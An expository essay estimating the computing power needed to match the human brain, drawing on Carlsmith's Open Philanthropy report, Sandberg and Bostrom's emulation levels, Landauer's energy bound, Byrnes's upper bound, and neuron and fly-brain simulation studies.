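In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in the positions of the atoms double every picosecond (10^-12 seconds). If the computer stores numbers to one part in 10^16, the simulated atoms will be in entirely the wrong places after about 53 picoseconds. Each additional decimal digit delays this by only about three picoseconds. To follow the atoms' true paths for one second, the program would have to store every number to about 300 billion digits.

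Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no simulation of a brain could keep producing nearly the same outputs as the original. They suggest requiring only that the program's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulated brain would then do something the real brain could have done, though not necessarily what it did.

For an upper bound, the simulated brain only needs to perform as well as a person, so it can reproduce a brain's typical behaviour without following its exact path. People can speak and do arithmetic even though heat constantly jostles the molecules in their brains. Similarly, climate models can describe a typical Oxford winter without being able to predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

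Small disturbances can still change individual decisions. Experimenters have influenced an animal's response to a sensation by stimulating a single neuron. A simulated chess player might therefore choose a different opening from the original, but would not play worse on average.

The right amount of noise may even be necessary. Some synapses and genes depend on so few molecules that chance affects whether a reaction happens. A simulation can supply this randomness with an ordinary random-number generator, unless the brain's noise contains a hidden pattern that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom see no evidence of such a pattern.

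The argument from typical behaviour covers random errors, but a force field can also be wrong in the same direction everywhere. The rate of a molecular change, such as the opening of an ion channel, depends on the energy E it requires, roughly as e^(−E/kT). T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Chemists consider an estimate of E accurate if it is within one kilocalorie per mole, but at body temperature an error of that size changes the rate by a factor of five. If every potassium channel in the simulated brain opened at five times the correct rate, the errors wouldn't average out. The neurons might adjust, as real neurons do by making more or fewer channels, or they might stop firing normally. More computation would help only if it allowed a more accurate force field.

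### A bound from the brain's energy use

A different approach bounds the brain's computing by the energy it uses. This needs no model of neurons, but the most general limits are too high to be useful. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lloyd that one kilogram of matter can perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Reaching that limit would require converting all of the mass into usable energy, and the computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

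Carlsmith's "limit method" uses a more modest limit, Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E_bit = kT ln 2.

Erasing a bit means resetting it to a standard value, whatever it was before. If it was equally likely to be 0 or 1, erasing it reduces two possible states to one and lowers the computer's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

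The brain gives off its heat through the skull and the blood, so the relevant temperature is about 310 kelvin (37 °C), even on a cold day. Erasing a bit then takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the most it can erase is

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Carlsmith makes two conservative assumptions here. Most estimates of the brain's power consumption are between 10 and 20 watts, and he uses 20. He also treats all of it as available for computation, although about 40% may go to maintenance, such as making proteins.

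The division simplifies the physics. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that Landauer derived his formula for a simple case with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. But the brain constantly takes in new information, its parts are correlated with each other, and it exchanges heat with more than one reservoir. Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation would be a large research project, but he accepts the division as a back-of-the-envelope upper bound on the number of bits the brain erases.

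### From erased bits to FLOP

To turn erased bits into FLOP, let r be the number of FLOP a program needs to reproduce what the brain achieves for each bit it could erase. Then

FLOP/s needed = r × 7 × 10^21.

If the brain worked like an ordinary computer, r would be easy to estimate. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so unless the computer saves its inputs, it erases at least 8 bits. That makes r at most 1/8 and gives about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the source of the figure near 10^21. Present-day multiplication circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the estimate to about 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this second estimate little weight because analogue circuits can multiply far more efficiently, using four to eight transistors for an 8-bit multiplication that takes a digital circuit about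 3,000.

But nobody knows whether the brain performs anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to explain the problem. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. This shows that 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge only if the old one is made of brick.

Carlsmith's argument therefore also requires that a minimal useful operation in the brain erase at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP be enough to reproduce what matters about the operation. If both are true, r is at most 1 and 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

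Riedel and the physicist Jared Kaplan both found these claims plausible. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off it into the eye, and the brain has to discard nearly all the information they carry to decide whether to dodge left or right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan says that useful computations generally erase about one bit per operation and seldom do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

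### Could the brain avoid erasing bits?

In principle, a computer can calculate without erasing anything. Multiplying two numbers loses information because many pairs have the same product, but a computer that also keeps one of the inputs can work out the other, as long as the one it keeps isn't zero. An operation is logically reversible if its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. Programmers can convert any program into reversible steps. According to Riedel, one method from 1989 makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower.

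If the brain computed reversibly, Landauer's principle would place almost no limit on how much computation it did. Wolpert doubts that reversible computing avoids the limit even in theory. He argues that reusing the machine requires erasing everything it stored along the way, which cancels the savings. Riedel disagrees, because a reversible computer can clear its intermediate results by running backwards instead of erasing them, and these results usually take up much more memory than the inputs and outputs.

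Even if reversible computing is possible, the brain seems badly suited to it. The brain would benefit only if its parts wasted almost no energy. A V100 chip, for example, uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP, so avoiding erasures would make almost no difference to its energy use. A typical electrical pulse in the cortex dissipates between 10^10 and 10^11 times kT, though it may carry only about one bit along a nerve fibre. Kaplan adds that the brain is warm, strengthens its signals to overcome noise and moves chemicals by diffusion, all of which produce waste heat.

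The evidence is mixed. Wolpert co-authored a study that found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, noted that if evolution found useful reversible mechanisms early, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thinks some nearly reversible processes in the brain could contribute to computation. But a hidden process of this kind would have to do most of the brain's computation, while the visible signals used large amounts of energy to do the rest.

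The evidence about waste also gives a bound without Landauer's principle. Cells get most of their energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP, which releases about 25 kT each time. At 20 watts, the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which gives a limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Physics alone doesn't establish the figure of ten, which is a judgement about how brains compute.

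### Could a digital program match the brain on that budget?

Even if every useful operation in the brain erases a bit, a digital program might need many FLOP to reproduce each one. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that proteins in the brain interact "for free", while a computer has to calculate the interactions. Wolpert likewise distinguishes reimplementing the brain's computation from emulating the brain, and expects that emulation could be substantially more demanding.

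The atomic simulation has an extreme r of about 10^22, because it needs 10^44 FLOP/s to imitate an organ that can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Nearly all of that computation tracks water molecules and other details that the brain may not use to compute. Landauer's principle limits how much information the brain can discard, but it gives no reason to think that a program can skip those details.

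The energy bound is weaker than a bound from simulation in one respect, because the limit method gives an amount of computing power without describing a program that could run on it. Riedel thinks it very reasonable to infer that 10^22 FLOP/s is enough, but only if we assume that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He would find it "fairly shocking" if that assumption were false.

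Kaplan thinks the true requirement is almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. He compares the calculation to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. He expects most of the brain's computation to show up as information passing between synapses. Neurons are similar across species, and he finds it hard to believe that each neuron in a simple animal with very few neurons does an enormous amount of hidden computing.

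Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he puts the probability that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He says he relies partly on the confidence of the experts he consulted and partly on other methods that give lower figures, and that he has not derived a "clean upper bound" from a physical limit. In the terms used earlier for simulations, 10^21 is a plausible estimate with a generous margin.

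The calculation does make very high estimates of the computation needed to match the brain harder to defend. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a program tracking the chemicals in every compartment of every neuron would take 10^25 FLOP/s, which is at least 1,400 FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Someone who thinks that no program using less compute could match a person has to explain why so many operations per bit are necessary.

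## Simulating a brain with less detail

The program that tracks the chemicals in every neuron needs 10^25 FLOP/s and is level 6 on a list of eleven levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the list from a scheme by John Fiala, a participant in their 2007 workshop. Each less detailed level leaves out more of the brain's mechanisms and needs less computation. Anyone who argues that an affordable computer could simulate a brain has to assume that some of these omissions are harmless.

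### From molecules to modules

The table starts with the most detailed simulation. Down to level 3, each program also tracks what the simpler programs beneath it track.

| Level | What the program tracks | What it leaves out | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Nothing known to matter | unknown | unknown |
| 10 | Single molecules | Quantum effects | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
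| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | Positions of single molecules | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The cell's internal layout | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 7 | Protein levels and gene activity | How proteins combine into complexes | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 6 | Levels of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Proteins and genes | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10^22 | 10,000 |
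| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and their synapses | Each neuron's shape and internal currents | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | Individual neurons and spikes | 10^15 | 50 |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | Everything inside a region | unknown | 0.00003 |
| 1 | Modules that process information | The brain's anatomy | unknown | unknown |

Level 6 leaves out the proteins and tracks about 100 smaller chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, updating them 10,000 times a second. Level 5 also leaves out most of those chemicals. It divides each neuron into about 10,000 short sections and calculates how the voltage in each one changes as ion channels open and close.

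At level 4 each cell becomes a point neuron, and the program also adjusts the strength of its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP for each of 10^15 synapses, 1,000 times a second. That comes to 10^19 FLOP/s, the safer figure for an upper bound, but their table gives 10^18. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), a survey of published estimates, both repeat the lower figure.

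Level 3 divides the brain's neurons into 10^8 groups of about 1,000 and tracks only each group's average activity. At level 2 the program connects whole brain regions, and at level 1 it ignores anatomy and processes information directly, as classic AI programs do. Sandberg and Bostrom give no computing figure for levels 1 and 2. To write such a program, someone would first have to know what each region computes.

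Less detailed programs generally need less computation but more understanding. Physicists understand well how molecules collide, but nobody knows what most brain areas compute. The builders of a molecular simulation don't need to know which molecules matter to thought, but the builders of a level 4 program do, because they leave nearly all of them out.

### Scale separation

The omissions are harmless if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has scale separation when one set of processes is orders of magnitude smaller or faster than another, and the larger, slower processes aren't sensitive to the details of the smaller ones. A program can then replace the small processes with a summary and still get the large ones right. For example, a program can imitate an old computer by copying what it does to its bits and ignoring the electric currents that represent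 them. Turbulence doesn't have scale separation, because small eddies affect large ones, so no one can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have such a cut-off. A program might replace individual molecules with their concentrations, or replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for how its strength changes. They think it less likely that a program could replace whole columns of cortex with single units. They don't show that any of these cut-offs exists. They list scale separation as an assumption of brain emulation, and add that proving the brain has none would show emulation to be infeasible.

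Such a proof would be less of a problem for an upper bound on AI, which requires only human-level performance. But without scale separation, we would need some other reason to think the simplified program performs well.

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly placed the necessary detail between levels 4 and 6 (10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s). Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if later ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that a program would need at least level 4 to capture what makes one brain different from another. He expected it to need level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and chance events at synapses contribute to computation.

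The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank 13 participants by name, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation probably aren't typical neuroscientists. The participants were also considering how to copy a particular person, which is harder than what an upper bound on AI requires.

The question of which biological details a brain emulation needs is central and unresolved, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report recommends that researchers answer it in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, by collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same animals, before anyone funds a mammal project.

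### What cells do for the brain

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson, who attended the workshop, gives a general reason to expect that a fairly simple model of a neuron will be enough. Cells are enormously complicated, but much of that complexity lets them reproduce, defend themselves and stay alive. An emulation needs to model only what a neuron does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send out signals.

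Hanson bets that brain cells make a simple contribution to what the brain does. Their contribution looks simple in the parts of early sight and sound processing that researchers have already imitated, and what a typical cell does for the body is simple in most other organs too. He thinks ordinary AI research will succeed first only if intelligence is simple and brain cells are irreducibly complex. He finds this combination unlikely, because people do a very wide range of tasks and it may take a complex system to do them all.

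The distinction between what a cell does for itself and what it does for the brain is sound, but the claim that the latter is simple generalises from the easiest cases. Carlsmith warns that neuroscience's successes may be a biased sample, since simple models may have failed elsewhere because the cells there aren't simple. He also notes that researchers can measure the inputs and outputs of sensory cells much more easily than those of cells deep in the cortex, which could explain the pattern even if the deeper cells are just as simple.

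Carlsmith starts his estimate in the same way. A process inside a cell can affect how well someone performs a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. So a program that reproduced every cell's signalling would match the brain's performance, whatever else it left out. This is hard to dispute, but it puts no limit on how much computation the signalling takes. Several experts told him that a neuron receives and sends too little information to do anything very elaborate. He finds this suggestive but points out that a short input can require a long calculation. RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor.

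### Counting spikes

Carlsmith calls his main approach the mechanistic method. It adds up three budgets:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling.

Standard signalling consists of spikes, the electrical pulses that cross synapses, and of each neuron's "decision" whether to fire a spike of its own.

To count the spikes, he starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and assumes that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Many earlier writers, including Bostrom in 1998, assumed a rate of about 100. The main evidence for the lower rate is the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

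Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. One is enough if the spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because the program then just adds one number to another. The higher figure covers Rahul Sarpeshkar's model, which uses 40 FLOP to follow the synapse's response over 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for whatever else might matter.

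At this point the estimate depends on judgement and is no longer an upper bound. Researchers can measure the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, and can round both up to be cautious. But the choice between 1 and 100 FLOP depends on which events at a synapse affect performance.

The program can also model firing decisions in more or less detail. A brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to recalculate each neuron's decision a thousand times a second, so neurons and synapses need about the same total computation. For 10^11 neurons, the simple threshold function common in artificial networks takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that imitates many real firing patterns takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks this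 is more detailed than the task requires and uses it as his high figure. However, one attempt to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulated neuron needed a network so large that a whole brain would take about 10^21.

The greatest uncertainty about firing decisions comes from dendrites, which may process signals before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a limit on how much computation this can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and the decision to fire might take 10 more. If ten dendritic branches first make a similar decision about 100 inputs each, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree can't have more of these decisions than inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

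But this calculation counts computation for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate counts it only when a spike arrives, which is much less often. If the branches need constant updating, having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could raise his total by the same factor.

The same difference in counting updates explains most of the gap between Carlsmith's figures and level 4 of the table, although both describe networks of whole neurons that fire. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second. With 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second or less, needs at most 10^15 FLOP/s at the same one FLOP per update. If nothing that matters happens at a synapse between spikes, which is a question about biology, this program gets the same answer because the updates it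 skips would only add zero.

### What Carlsmith assumes to be cheap

Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The brain grows new synapses slowly, so simulating their growth should add little computation. Simple rules for strengthening or weakening a synapse take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Still, he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Learning would also take much more computation if it depended on chemistry that continues between spikes. If each of 10^14 synapses had ten chemical variables that the program had to update 100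 times a second, learning would take at least 10^17 FLOP/s.

He also assumes that several other kinds of signalling would add little to the total:

- Neuropeptides and similar chemicals clearly affect behaviour, but they spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet.
- Glia are about as numerous as neurons and probably process some information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.
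- Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, are thought to be much rarer than chemical ones. They are also very fast. If a program had to update them every millisecond, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer to stay negligible.
- The electric fields around neurons and the flow of blood affect many cells at once, and there is little evidence that either matters to performance.

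These reasons suggest that the additions are small but don't prove it, because a slow process can still need a lot of calculation. Carlsmith says he relies mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat these mechanisms as secondary, and he accepts that they may do so because of outdated assumptions or because their instruments can't yet measure the alternatives.

### From a range to a best guess

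The total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this range a "plausible ballpark" and says that his high and low choices are "neither principled nor fully independent". He doesn't present 10^17 as an upper bound. He gives better than even odds that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough computation, but has to go a million times higher, to 10^21, for odds better than nine in ten.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking the range too high more persuasive than the reasons for thinking it too low. One reason it may be too high is an analogy with computer chips. Someone who didn't understand a V100 chip might allow one FLOP per clock tick for each of its 20 billion transistors and estimate its capacity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can deliver. Counting synapses might exaggerate the brain's capacity in the same way. Recordings also suggest that about ten variables can describe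 the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, so simulating each neuron separately may be wasteful. But ignorance of how a system works can produce errors in both directions, and he notes that a simulation at the wrong level of detail might not perform the task at all.

Later writers have used such figures as units. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 as a benchmark for estimating how many digital minds there could be. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) chooses 10^16 from a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and explains that this is a unit for comparison, not a claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

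### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a program that already does the job of some part of the brain, then scales up the computing power it uses to the size of the whole brain. The method's great advantage is that nobody has to decide which biological details matter to that part, because the program works without them.

Moravec used the retina, which sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. In his experience with robot vision, detecting either took about 100 calculations, and he assumed that the retina does this ten times a second:

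10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Scaling up the retina's estimated computation by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Together, the two retina-based estimates for the brain cover eight orders of magnitude.

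The networks may be much larger than necessary, since researchers haven't yet established how small a network could do the same job. Moravec's programs may be too simple, since they do only part of the job. The multiplication also assumes that the rest of the brain resembles a retina, which even a perfect artificial retina wouldn't establish, and the retina probably learns much less than the cortex does. Because it relies on this assumption, the functional method does not give a bound. Carlsmith gives it less weight than the mechanistic method.

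He has the same trouble with the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can label ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, using 10^10 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex only labelled pictures and contained 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also learns, fills in gaps in moving images and, in mice, responds to the animal's own movements. Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the brain areas that do similar work. AI Impacts reports that he concluded a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. AI Impacts found published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s across all methods.

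### Byrnes's bound

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound". He means the computation needed to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, once people have known how to build one for a few years. He starts from Carlsmith's method and lowers the figures:

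1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and neurons fire closer to 0.1 times a second than once, so there are 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.
2. One FLOP is enough for each.
3. An efficient program would need perhaps 100 times less than this, because it could carry out the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons that carry it out.
4. Brains also spend effort on things a scientist doesn't need, such as smell, and evolution didn't design them for science.

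To illustrate the third step, Byrnes compares multiplying two numbers on a laptop with using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a computer whose clock was a thousand times faster, although less exact imitations had played the same games on ordinary computers in the 1990s.

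Calling the estimate "conservative" depends on the third step's factor of 100, which Byrnes says he is giving "without justification". Without that factor, 10^14 is the top of his range for the simplest model of a synapse. The analogies show that exact imitation can waste a lot of computation, but the people who wrote the more efficient imitations knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody knows the brain's learning method well enough to say how much computation a direct version would save.

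Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough. This is modest confidence for an upper bound. The estimate allows for problems with memory as well as arithmetic. He thinks the most likely failure is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will use far more computation to compensate. That would increase the computation used in practice, but not the minimum that the best method needs.

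Another objection is that the brain's operations are sparse. At any moment, only a few synapses are receiving spikes, and each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Graphics cards reach their rated speed when they multiply dense grids of numbers, in which almost every entry is nonzero. If real synapses filled a tenth of such a grid, the grid would have 10^15 entries, and recalculating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. The synapses' strengths would also have to be read from memory. A card can read about 10^12 bytes a second, so if each of 10^14 operations per second needed its own byte, reading them would take about 100 cards.

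Byrnes doesn't think a program would have to store the synapses one by one. He estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The card could read that much only ten times a second and couldn't hold it all in its memory. Byrnes kept his original probabilities. He had already argued that most of what people know goes unused during any particular thought, so a program might not need to read all of it.

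Sparseness doesn't increase the number of useful operations, so it doesn't refute the figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, but it does mean that a computer with that rating might be unable to run the program. For simulations of mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, rather than raw processing power.

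## Tests of simplified brain models

People who simulate brains report three kinds of success that are easily confused: running a network with as many neurons as some animal has, predicting the activity recorded from a real nervous system, and reproducing an animal's behaviour. Running a large network mainly tests the computer, and a program can predict recorded activity well without doing anything an animal does. The claim that simple neurons are enough for human-level AI is about performance, so reproducing behaviour is the most direct evidence for it.

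### Copying one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to copy a single neuron. The neuron was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with twelve ion channels in each section of its dendrites. They sent random spikes into its synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict the firing to the nearest millisecond from the same input.

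They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron in which the effect of each input gradually fades. A network with one hidden unit could copy it. The pyramidal cell was much harder, and they got a good match only with a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. In the 2021 journal version, they put the necessary depth at five to eight layers. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers came close.

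Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. These pass current only if the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer matched it just as well. The modelled cell still had its branches and other channels, so biological detail in general did not make it hard to copy.

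Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network would cost for a whole brain. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 different ways, and the other six layers each combine 128 channels over 35 milliseconds in 128 ways:

(1,278 × 35 × 128) + (6 × 128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9 million multiplications.

Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network repeats them all every millisecond, so it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, four orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's own range.

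He calls this interesting but not strong evidence for a high estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one that their training failed to find might do equally well. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each.

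In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial neuron that keeps several slowly fading memories of its input and combines new input with them through a small network. It matched the same pyramidal cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, where the seven-layer network had needed about ten million. A version that first adds up neighbouring synapses on each branch needed only 8,000. By their count, it takes 18 million FLOP to process a sample, and their training samples lasted half a second, which gives roughly 4 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This is about 500 times lower than the estimate from three years earlier, which was based on the same cell and data.

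Spieler and colleagues also fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the data, but it performed badly. When comparing a millisecond in which the cell fired with one in which it didn't, the model got about 9% of pairs the wrong way round. A branching version with 5,329 adjustable parameters got less than 1% wrong. Matching the cell well required between 10 and 20 memory variables that decay over time, far more than point neurons usually have.

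A point neuron therefore can't replace this cell one for one, but a program that needs fairly little compute can. Neither result shows how much precision a thinking brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that if single neurons could do work that otherwise takes a large network, that would be very strong evidence against simple models. But he warns against inferring such an ability from how hard a neuron is to predict, since predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can.

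Part of that test now exists in simulation. *What can a neuron compute (2026)* reports that simulated pyramidal cells draw on more of their dendrites' nonlinear effects as a task gets harder, and that they do markedly worse without them. This makes it more plausible that dendrites do useful work, but it concerns one cell working alone. In a network, several simple neurons might replace one complicated neuron. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons (2026)* treats the choice as a budget,

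P = N(k_e + k_c),

where P is the total number of adjustable numbers, N is the number of neurons, and each neuron gets k_e numbers for its internal workings and k_c for its connections. With P fixed, more complicated neurons mean fewer of them. If a larger number of simple neurons can do the same work for the same budget, the complexity of real neurons is no reason to expect AI to need more computation.

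### Running a very large network

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Japan presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The program follows ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron, rather than treating the neuron as a single point (Allen Institute, *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*).

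GeekWire reports that the team built the simulation from databases of cell types and connections. It therefore doesn't reproduce the synapses of any particular mouse, and the university's term "virtual copy" is too generous. The published animation shows the cortex at rest, with no task to perform. Arkhipov described the work as a technical milestone that gives confidence in building much larger models. The simulation is good evidence that a computer can run a network of this size and detail, but it provides little evidence about whether the simplifications are harmless.

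Other teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on clusters of graphics chips, using much simpler neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues class these as feasibility tests. They estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with neurons of one to five compartments would need about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One recent graphics chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has yet simulated a mouse brain that behaves like a mouse, even though the computing speed needed for a simplified one is readily available.

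In Europe, the Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the EU's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about a billion euros. In a guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Max Schons, the report's project leader, says the projects produced useful tools and data, but that several of their original goals proved harder than expected.

### Predicting what neurons do

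The best evidence in favour of simple neuron models comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of the fly's central brain into a network of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons with about 50 million synaptic connections. All the neurons follow the same rule and stay silent until stimulated. A neuron's effect on another increases with the number of synapses connecting it to that neuron, and its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team took the other biological constants from earlier work and chose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse.

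A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of it. When the team stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. The response therefore depends on the real wiring, not just the size of the network.

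The team then stimulated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis move, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of those did. That is 95% accuracy, but predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%. More informatively, the model identified ten of the 14 types that moved the proboscis, with one false positive. With stimulation at 200 spikes a second, it wrongly predicted movement for five more types.

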